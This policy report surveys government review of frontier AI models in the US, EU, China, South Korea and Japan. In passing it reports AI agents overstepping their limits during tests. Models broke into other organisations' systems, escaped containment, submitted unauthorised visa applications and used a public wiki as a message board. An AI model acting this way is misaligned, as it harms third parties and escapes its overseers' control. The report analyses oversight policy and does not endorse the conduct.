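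The Zero Energy result also changed official advice, which can be valuable even if the test never affects a launch. Haigh told organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix known flaws within hours instead of days. He expects freely downloadable models to match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability during 2027, and developers will not be able to cut off an attacker's access to them.

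Launches that a government test result stopped or delayed are much harder to find. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks when AISI published its findings. OpenAI said it had added protections and required extra security checks for wider access, but did not attribute these changes to AISI's test. Four days before Kimi K3 was due to become available for public download, the testers reported that the safeguards had not prevented the model from attempting attacks.

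## The US voluntary review before release

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is the US government's main attempt to see dangerous models before they go on sale. Developers may give officials up to 30 days to examine a model that is unusually good at hacking before other organisations get it, but they can refuse. The administration finished the detailed rules in August but didn't publish them, so most of what outsiders know comes from the order's text and from people briefed on the meetings.

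### How the review works

Trump told the heads of the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks, to design the review. They had 60 days and had to consult the White House's cyber and science advisers and the director of NIST. The text of the order that the White House sent to the Federal Register does not mention CAISI, which already had testing agreements with five developers.

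The three agencies first had to build a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at cyberattacks, and choose a threshold on it. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting CISA, the Pentagon and the White House advisers. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company may have to ask how close its next model is to the threshold.

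The agencies also had to write a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The public launch comes later, so if the government used all 30 days and the partners then had the model to themselves for two weeks, the public would get it 44 days after the government did.

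The partners' early access should give defenders a head start. A bank that gets a model before criminals do can use it to find and fix flaws in its own software. Trump also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, though a small hospital may have nobody who can use such a model. A new clearinghouse under the Treasury would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

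The order does not specify what officials must test during the 30 days, what counts as a bad result or what a developer should do about one. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot appeal under the order.

The clause ruling out mandatory licensing only stops officials from using this section of the order as authority for a licence or "preclearance" requirement. They keep their powers under other laws, such as export controls. A developer's freedom to refuse a review therefore depends partly on how the government could use those powers against it.

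### How 90 days became 30

The administration had considered stricter versions. In early May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a plan that would have required the Pentagon to safety-test models used by federal, state and local governments. By mid-May, officials had drafted an order with a 90-day review. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but postponed the ceremony because of his own concerns about the policy, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). The version he signed 12 days later shortened the review to about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

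The evidence about who wanted what is weaker. Tech Jack Solutions, summarising other news reports, wrote that leading developers, reportedly including OpenAI and Anthropic, had pushed for 14 days. It also cited reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, an investor who had advised Trump on AI, called the President before he withdrew the draft. The White House had not confirmed the calls. According to CGTN (2026), Sacks's involvement surprised White House staff, who had believed he supported the order. Shortly afterwards, he wrote on X that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America".

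Sources also disagree about whether the 90-day review would have been compulsory. Tech Jack Solutions calls it mandatory, while Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) describes a voluntary review that was only shortened. Semafor quotes Politico, which called the change the AI industry's "latest victory". If the companies did ask for 14 days, the victory was partial, because they got a review of up to twice that length.

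### What 30 days costs a developer

A month matters because developers overtake each other quickly. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. From February 2024 to June 2026, a developer's lead on that index lasted a median of 49 days.

Suppose a developer has a model ready that would take the lead, and a rival will launch a better one 49 days later without any review. A review then shortens the developer's lead as follows:

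| Length of review | Days in the lead | Share of the lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 0% |
| 14 days (the companies' reported request) | 35 | 29% |
| 30 days (the maximum in the order) | 19 | 61% |
| 90 days (the abandoned draft) | 0 | 100% |

Under the 90-day draft, the developer would launch 41 days after its rival and never lead. Even under the signed order, a full review would eliminate a lead of only four weeks.

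The delay probably hurts a developer less than this suggests. If the rival's model also goes through a 30-day review, both companies launch a month late and the first still leads for 49 days. Officials may finish early, and the developer can prepare for launch during the review. Leading an index also matters less than it may seem, because business customers rarely switch suppliers as often as every seven weeks.

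A voluntary review puts a developer at the greatest disadvantage when its competitors skip it. Companies that cooperate therefore have a commercial reason to want the same review for everyone, while companies that have fallen behind have a reason to decline it.

### The framework nobody has published

A White House official said the framework was complete by its 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the final text with companies including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, but did not let anyone scan or photograph it. On 9 September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the companies were essentially relying on memory of the rules they are supposed to follow.

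Most of the leaked details are in an earlier report, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting. The framework reportedly defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source said the government was in effect telling companies they would know when they were making a new frontier model.

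That definition differs from the one in the order, which depends on a measured level of hacking ability and does not distinguish between open and closed models. Companies told Axios in September that they still did not know how officials would define a covered model or who would review it, though the NSA's benchmark may determine which models are risky enough to be covered.

Leaving out open models probably makes little difference for Chinese ones, because their developers are unlikely to volunteer for an American review and CAISI can download the models anyway. It matters more when an American company plans to release a powerful open model. Nobody can recall the copies once people have downloaded them, so a check before release is more useful than it is for a closed model.

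Open-model companies disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. They face fewer obstacles, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". That worry seems reasonable because, although the government doesn't officially approve anything, a salesperson can still tell customers that federal officials spent a month reviewing the product.

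During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. According to Axios, "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to include the developer's own staff. If she is right, the review would also restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which is one way a model can do damage before launch. But the wording could equally refer to government employees.

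The administration has given little explanation for keeping the framework private. Unlike the benchmark, the framework is apparently unclassified, but the official told Axios that this did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished, and there has been no sign of its publication since.

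### Models the government has reviewed

The best-documented case since August is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, confirmed that the administration had reviewed the model. He described the review as a "productive process" and told Axios that it was voluntary, "but we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

Neither side has said whether the NSA designated Astra a covered frontier model, how long officials had it or what they found. Altman spoke on 2 September, 29 days after the White House presented the framework. If the review began after that meeting, it took less than the full 30 days, but it could have started earlier because the government was already reviewing models without a framework.

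The earlier reviews were improvised. In June the government put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market until the company strengthened their security. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Google gave officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before announcing it in July.

The White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners, and Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", as McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. OpenAI released the model more widely on 9 July, about two weeks later. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the administration but gave no details, according to Smillie (2026) in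 *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*.

This is stronger evidence that the government can affect a launch than anything in CAISI's published record, but it is weak evidence that the review improved safety, because outsiders don't know whether OpenAI fixed a serious flaw or changed some settings to satisfy an official. Approving customers one at a time also looks much more like licensing than the process in the order does, even if OpenAI agreed to it.

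### Objections to the review

**The NSA's role.** The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The order does have other agencies help design the benchmark, and it requires the director to consult several of them. But they all belong to the same administration, and the director alone makes the final decision.

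Liu proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as independent assessors. They already do secure work for defence agencies and don't depend on AI developers for money. Officials with security clearance would still make the final decision. She accepts that this would add time and cost. The extra time would be hard to fit into a 30-day review, but the centres could do much of their work beforehand by checking the benchmark itself.

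Representative Lori Trahan wants oversight in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it. The NSA's advantage is its classified knowledge of real cyberattacks, most of which a civilian agency would have to get from others. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it might want to use a model it is supposed to be assessing as a threat. The order leaves the limits on such use to the framework, which outsiders can't read.

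**Trusted partners.** The order has no criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access. A security company that gets a model weeks before its competitors can find flaws first and advertise its early access. Liu wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Officials may need the flexibility to add a water company or a software maker quickly after finding a particular danger, but they could still publish the basic qualifications and tell allies whether a foreign government can qualify.

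In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the framework on 9 September. The signatories ranged from the liberal Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for security reasons, but argued that secrecy favours the large companies that know the rules and leaves Congress to write a law without seeing the system it might replace.

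The administration has good reason to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and an attacker could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. These risks don't justify hiding how to request a review, which agencies take part or how they protect a company's model. Publishing those details would help smaller developers comply without telling attackers much they could use.

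Two other critics differ on how voluntary the framework is. Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said on X that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Both have a point, because a company can refuse but may feel that refusing is unwise when it has just watched the government restrict Anthropic's models.

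The order's benchmark measures only cyber ability, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen unless the model was also good at hacking. This is partly because CAISI can examine biological and chemical dangers under its own agreements. The framework's reference to "national security risks" may also be broader than the benchmark. But AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* finds that, based on what has leaked, many of the main concerns about AI safety still seem to be missing.

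The timing is a bigger weakness. The White House encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This lets testers examine nearly the same product that customers will use, but the review comes too late to prevent accidents like the Hugging Face attack. In the week of the August meeting, Meta became the third large developer to disclose that a model had broken into another company's systems during a safety test. Its Muse Spark 1.1 had gained internet access because an outside testing firm, Irregular, had misconfigured the test. The framework had no process for publicly reporting such incidents.

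### The White House accord

Six AI companies added to their promises on 29 September by agreeing to private audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which attended the August meeting, did not sign the accord.

The accord covers more of a model's life cycle than the June order does. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the companies will monitor models during training and deployment for biological and chemical threats as well as cyber risks. An internal team at each company will check that the controls work and fix any problems. The external auditor and the board committee will provide further checks on the company's staff.

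The accord fits on one page, so it leaves a lot for the companies to decide. CNA reported that at a meeting on 3 December they agreed to set up the internal teams and announce a process for putting the controls in place by the end of the month. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The published milestones don't cover what the auditor must examine, whether the public will see its report or what happens if the auditor finds that a company has broken the accord.

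Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as self-regulation. The deadlines still make it more useful than a general promise to behave responsibly, because by January anyone can ask a company to name its auditor, and a company that hasn't hired one will have to explain why.

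Anthropic and OpenAI made a separate promise that could give outsiders a much earlier look at their models. In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator working inside the company could watch a model as it develops and notice when a test starts to go wrong, whereas an auditor might visit once a year and read documents.

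That could fill the gap left by the government's late review, if the evaluators get access to models during training and to the records of failed tests. They would also need permission to share their findings outside the company. Without it, they could discover a serious danger and be unable to warn the government or the public.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that will coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will also run a working group on the accord. The two officials are therefore responsible for following up on the voluntary promises, but they have no new power to enforce them.

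The Force has 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI. That period would end on 1 February 2027 if counted from Trump's announcement, but Stan counts from 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, which puts the deadline on 12 February. At that meeting, members agreed to ask the President's science advisers for a report on AI risks, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account.

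The Force has been firmer about incidents. Its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the Force's vice chairs, will build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

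A day after the first meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents while companies train or test AI agents. They include stopping unwanted behaviour, confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices are voluntary, although the leaders' warning makes reporting sound compulsory.

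The guidance at least defines what developers should look for. In a "control incident", an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders among the agencies' examples, so an incident doesn't have to involve an attack on a computer. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but didn't.

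If an outsider tricks an agent with malicious instructions, the resulting harm doesn't count as a control incident, because the agent was following someone's instructions. It can still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, so a reporting system would need to cover both. Otherwise a company could leave out a serious breach by blaming a hacker instead of the model.

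## Required evaluation in the European Union, China and South Korea

Developers can legally decline the American review under Executive Order 14409, but the European Union, China and South Korea require evaluation by law. The three governments look for quite different things. The EU's duties for the most powerful models concern dangers such as weapons and loss of control. Chinese officials mostly check what a chatbot will say to the public. South Korea's safety duty covers only the very largest models, and companies currently face no fine for ignoring it.

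### Which models the EU covers

The EU's AI Act requires every developer that offers a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

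artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the EU's definition of systemic risk. It covers risks specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU market, either because a model reaches so many people or because harm to health, safety, rights or society could spread widely. This definition is abstract enough that lawyers could dispute whether a given model fits, so the legislators added a numerical threshold. Under *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes this threshold as a way to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were making at the time.

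A developer can work out roughly where a model will fall before training starts, using a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. To process one token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which makes 2 operations per parameter. Training also works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 more operations per parameter.

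Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is just above the EU's threshold and about an eighth of the 10^26 threshold in California's frontier AI law. A computing cluster just large enough to fall under Biden's revoked reporting rule could in theory complete this training in 33 hours.

| Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
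|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 400 billion | 50 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The first row could also describe a much bigger model. Many developers build "mixture of experts" models, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, and the formula counts only those. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them per token would fall below the EU's threshold.

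The formula can also give too low a figure, because the Act counts all training computation and developers now use a lot of it in later stages, when the model attempts problems and learns from the results. The Act doesn't count the computation that the finished model uses to answer questions, even though AISI's tests showed that allowing more of it can make a model better at hacking.

Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, so the Commission can also designate a model below the computing threshold as posing a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its Scientific Panel, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists the criteria it must consider, such as the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data. The developer of a model above the threshold can try to show that the model's capabilities don't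 present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

The Commission can also raise or lower the threshold. Better training methods let developers get the same ability from less computation, which is a reason to lower it. But as chips get cheaper, more unremarkable models will pass 10^25, and the AI Office will have to supervise them all unless the threshold rises.

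### What the developer has to do

activeMind.legal's *Article 55* lists a developer's main duties. The developer must evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial (red-team) testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and protect the model from attackers.

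The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. This range is much broader than that of the NSA's cyber benchmark.

The Act has no list of tests and no pass mark. Most of the practical detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to work roughly like this:

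1. It writes a framework that defines levels of risk and sets out in advance which ones it will not accept.
2. It tests each new model for the main dangers, usually with the help of independent outside evaluators.
3. It compares the results with its framework and decides whether to release the model, add safeguards or hold it back.
4. It sends the AI Office a report explaining that decision.
5. It monitors the model after release and reports serious incidents within fixed times, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

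OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta has the same legal duties as the others but has to show in another way that it meets them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* also mentions this option.

Signing the code may matter most for outside testing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told reporters in November that the AI Act requires developers of very capable models to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing, but the commitment to use outside experts comes from the code. A company that hasn't signed could argue that a good internal team is enough.

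The EU's system is mandatory, but developers do not need permission to release a model. The AI Office can act on a developer's report, but the model may already be on sale by then. Developers also set their own limits on risk, so two companies could get the same alarming result, make opposite decisions and both be following the code, at least until the Commission objects.

### What the Commission can do

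The Commission can take a series of steps against a developer, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out by article:

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information |
| 92 | Evaluate the model itself, or appoint experts to do so |
| 93 | Order the developer to meet its duties or reduce a risk; restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it |
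| 101 | Fine the developer |

The European Commission has the power that CAISI and AISI most obviously lack, to require the evaluation of a model. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a regulation that entered into force on 10 August, sets out the details. The Commission can demand the source code, the model weights and access to the computers that host the model. It can also ask for every level of access that the company gives its own employees, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers are using it.

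The developer may not impose limits that seriously hamper the test. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the testers' activity, so that the company can't learn the test questions.

Outside experts can run the evaluation, but the Commission must first consider their ties to AI developers, including any contracts in at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible but will be awkward to apply, because the most experienced testing firms have mostly worked for those developers.

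Before ordering changes, the Commission normally holds a "structured dialogue" in which the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make legally binding. For example, a company might offer to delay a hacking feature until it has better safeguards. If the Commission made that commitment binding, the company would break the law by releasing the feature early.

In urgent cases, when there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding, even before it opens formal proceedings. No American or British testing body has a comparable emergency power.

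A developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can ask to see the file. The draft regulation had allowed at least 14 days, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The Commission generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million:

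- For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is only €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million.
- For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, 3% is €1.2 billion, so that is the maximum.

The Commission can also fine a developer for giving false, incomplete or misleading information, or for refusing access to a model. Without these fines, a company with something to hide might be better off refusing to answer.

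Fines are likely to be well below the maximum. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in July the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. That is well under 1% of the annual revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet. For a developer with many European customers, a withdrawal order would probably hurt more than a fine.

### What the AI Office has done since August

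The Commission's powers over these developers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first requests for information the same month. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date seems more likely.

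Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first went to recipients including developers of some of the most advanced models, and concerned security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the Office's informal talks. The larger figure, which news reports tend to quote, therefore refers to companies contacted about copyright and transparency, not safety.

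Early in September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had submitted an incident report, but its spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when. The date matters because the code would have given the company five days to file its report if the episode counted as a serious cybersecurity breach. Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks before the public confirmation.

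On 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control and that the Commission could recall a model. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had already gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. The Commission is also building secure environments so that it can test the most advanced models without relying on what developers tell it.

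By October, the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's hacking incidents, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page records that the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of their models.

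On 6 November the AI Office sent the two companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

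That is a serious problem for any law that relies on incident reports, because a developer can't report something it hasn't noticed. Fines for late reports might make companies report known incidents sooner, but companies would need better monitoring to find the rest. In its first requests, the AI Office did at least ask how developers monitor their models.

The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined either company or said that it has ordered an evaluation of any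 model.

### Whether the Act covers a failed test

Both companies' models broke into other organisations during tests, which may put the incidents outside the AI Act. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, specialists therefore think the Act doesn't apply to these incidents. A Commission official disagrees, saying it can apply once a model escapes its test and affects the EU market.

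The specialists' reading of the text is a natural one. The legislators wanted companies to experiment freely before selling anything, and an accident during an experiment doesn't turn the model into a product. If the model had never been on sale, its developer can also argue that a provider's duties had not yet begun.

The Commission could reasonably reply that an attack on a real company's servers takes place in real-world conditions, whatever the testers intended. It could also reply that Article 55 explicitly covers risks from a model's development, which would mean very little if events before release could never count.

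Bloomberg's sources describe a third approach, under which a company would breach the rules by failing to assess risks properly during internal research. This looks like the strongest case against a company that already sells powerful models in Europe, because the Commission would be criticising its risk management rather than the experiment itself. The case would be stronger still if the escaped model was already on sale.

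If the exemption covers these incidents, the EU's rules will miss accidents during testing, just as the American review does.

### Who will do the work

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds. The Office's safety and compliance units had 71 people at about the time enforcement began, with roughly 40 more posts expected in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

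That would bring the two units to about 111 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about 49 more than the units would have.

Hiring has been slow. In 2025 the Office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, as Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported. It has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as adviser. The Office's present staff can probably review companies' replies to its questions and build a case against two companies. Evaluating several frontier models at once, with full access to their weights, would be much harder, given that AISI spent five months building a single hacking range.

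### China's assessment before a service opens

China has required assessments for longer than the EU has. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, a company needs a security assessment and a filing if its public service could influence opinion or mobilise people, which covers practically any general chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the system with its provincial offices.

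The company first tests its service against a technical standard, alone or with an outside firm. It sends the provincial office its assessment and material such as its test questions and list of blocked keywords. Officials there can test the service with their own questions before passing the application to Beijing. The Interim Measures call the last step a filing, but in practice it works much like a licence, because a company that needs one can't properly open its service without it.

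The current standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, though a company that wants its filing accepted has little reason to ignore it. The standard divides the dangers into 31 risks and sets minimum numbers for three tests:

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers acceptable? | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
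| Does the service refuse what it should? | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer what it should? | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The third test prevents a company from passing the second with a chatbot that refuses every question. It must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, which a cautious developer might prefer the chatbot to avoid.

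The company must also check its training data. Reviewers read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. This requirement reaches further into model development than CAISI's agreements are known to.

Most of the 31 risks concern content. They include breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of individual rights, and inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine. A question about making a bomb could fall under terrorism or violence, but the assessors check whether the service refuses to answer, not whether the underlying model can explain how to make one.

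A 95% refusal rate is also a low standard for dangerous requests. If each new wording had an independent 5% chance of being answered, somebody who tried 20 wordings would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. A censor who wants to keep most users away from a topic may tolerate that, but a single good answer could be enough for someone making a weapon.

The standard has no test like AISI's hacking ranges, in which a model works through a network by itself, and no comparison of novices doing laboratory work with and without the model. The assessment covers a finished service with its filters running, so it reveals little about what someone could do with a downloaded copy. DeepSeek runs a public chatbot in China, yet its most secure model complied with nearly all the malicious requests in CAISI's jailbreak test.

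The Interim Measures don't apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China. The filing system therefore wouldn't cover an agent that escaped during an internal test, and the EU's AI Act might not either.

Chinese officials know about the more serious dangers. An October 2023 draft of the standard's predecessor told developers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help to make biological weapons, but did not include a test for any of these. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese authorities published in September 2025, discusses weapons and loss of control at more length, but it is guidance and has no penalties of its own. China has the kind of compulsory pre-release check that many Western safety advocates want, but uses it mostly to control speech.

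### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, both promotes data centres and regulates AI. A presidential decree sets the threshold for the safety duty at 10^26 operations of training compute, ten times the EU's. The example model with 100 billion parameters would fall under the European rules but not the Korean ones.

A developer above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. It must also set up a system for handling safety incidents and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Other parts of the law require companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and large foreign companies to appoint a local representative.

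According to officials, no model, Korean or foreign, met the test when the law took effect, so the safety duty didn't lead to any evaluations. Their statement was surprising because Epoch AI had estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. But computing power alone doesn't qualify a model. The decree has further conditions, including that the model could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

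The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry can fine a developer for skipping the safety assessment only if the developer disobeys an order to comply. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so none is likely before 22 January 2027.

Japan has gone further in the same direction with its AI Promotion Act, which took full effect in September 2025 and has no fines or other penalties for AI companies. Businesses are supposed to try to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate cases of harm and offer guidance. A company that ignored the officials might still lose public trust or government business, or break another law.

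For a frontier developer, a $20,000 fine is almost the same as no fine. The more important difference is that Korean law requires covered developers to complete a specific task and specifies where to send the results. Legal departments at large companies generally make them follow such requirements even when the fine is trivial, but Japan's law gives those departments almost nothing to enforce.

### The effect on investment

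Companies and some politicians object that rules like these drive investment away. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause important parts of the AI Act for two years. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The basic argument about investment is reasonable, because investors dislike uncertainty and legal costs leave start-ups with less money for engineers.

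Some of the best evidence on how regulation affects technology investment comes from an older law, the EU's data protection regulation of 2018. In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after the regulation took effect. They found 17.6% fewer deals a week in the EU than the American trend would have predicted, and the average deal was 39.6% smaller.

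These effects are large, but the study covers only the first few months, when confusion was probably greatest. The data regulation also applied to almost any company with customer records, while the 10^25 threshold covers only developers of very large models. The result is therefore a better warning about the Act's postponed rules for high-risk products, which affect far more small companies, than about its rules for very large models.

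Comparing the United States with Britain makes the case against the frontier rules look weaker. Private investors put $109.1 billion into American AI in 2024 and $4.5 billion into British AI, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. Britain had no law like the AI Act, so something other than such a law must explain most of the gap, such as the size of the home market, the supply of venture capital or the fact that the largest technology companies are American.

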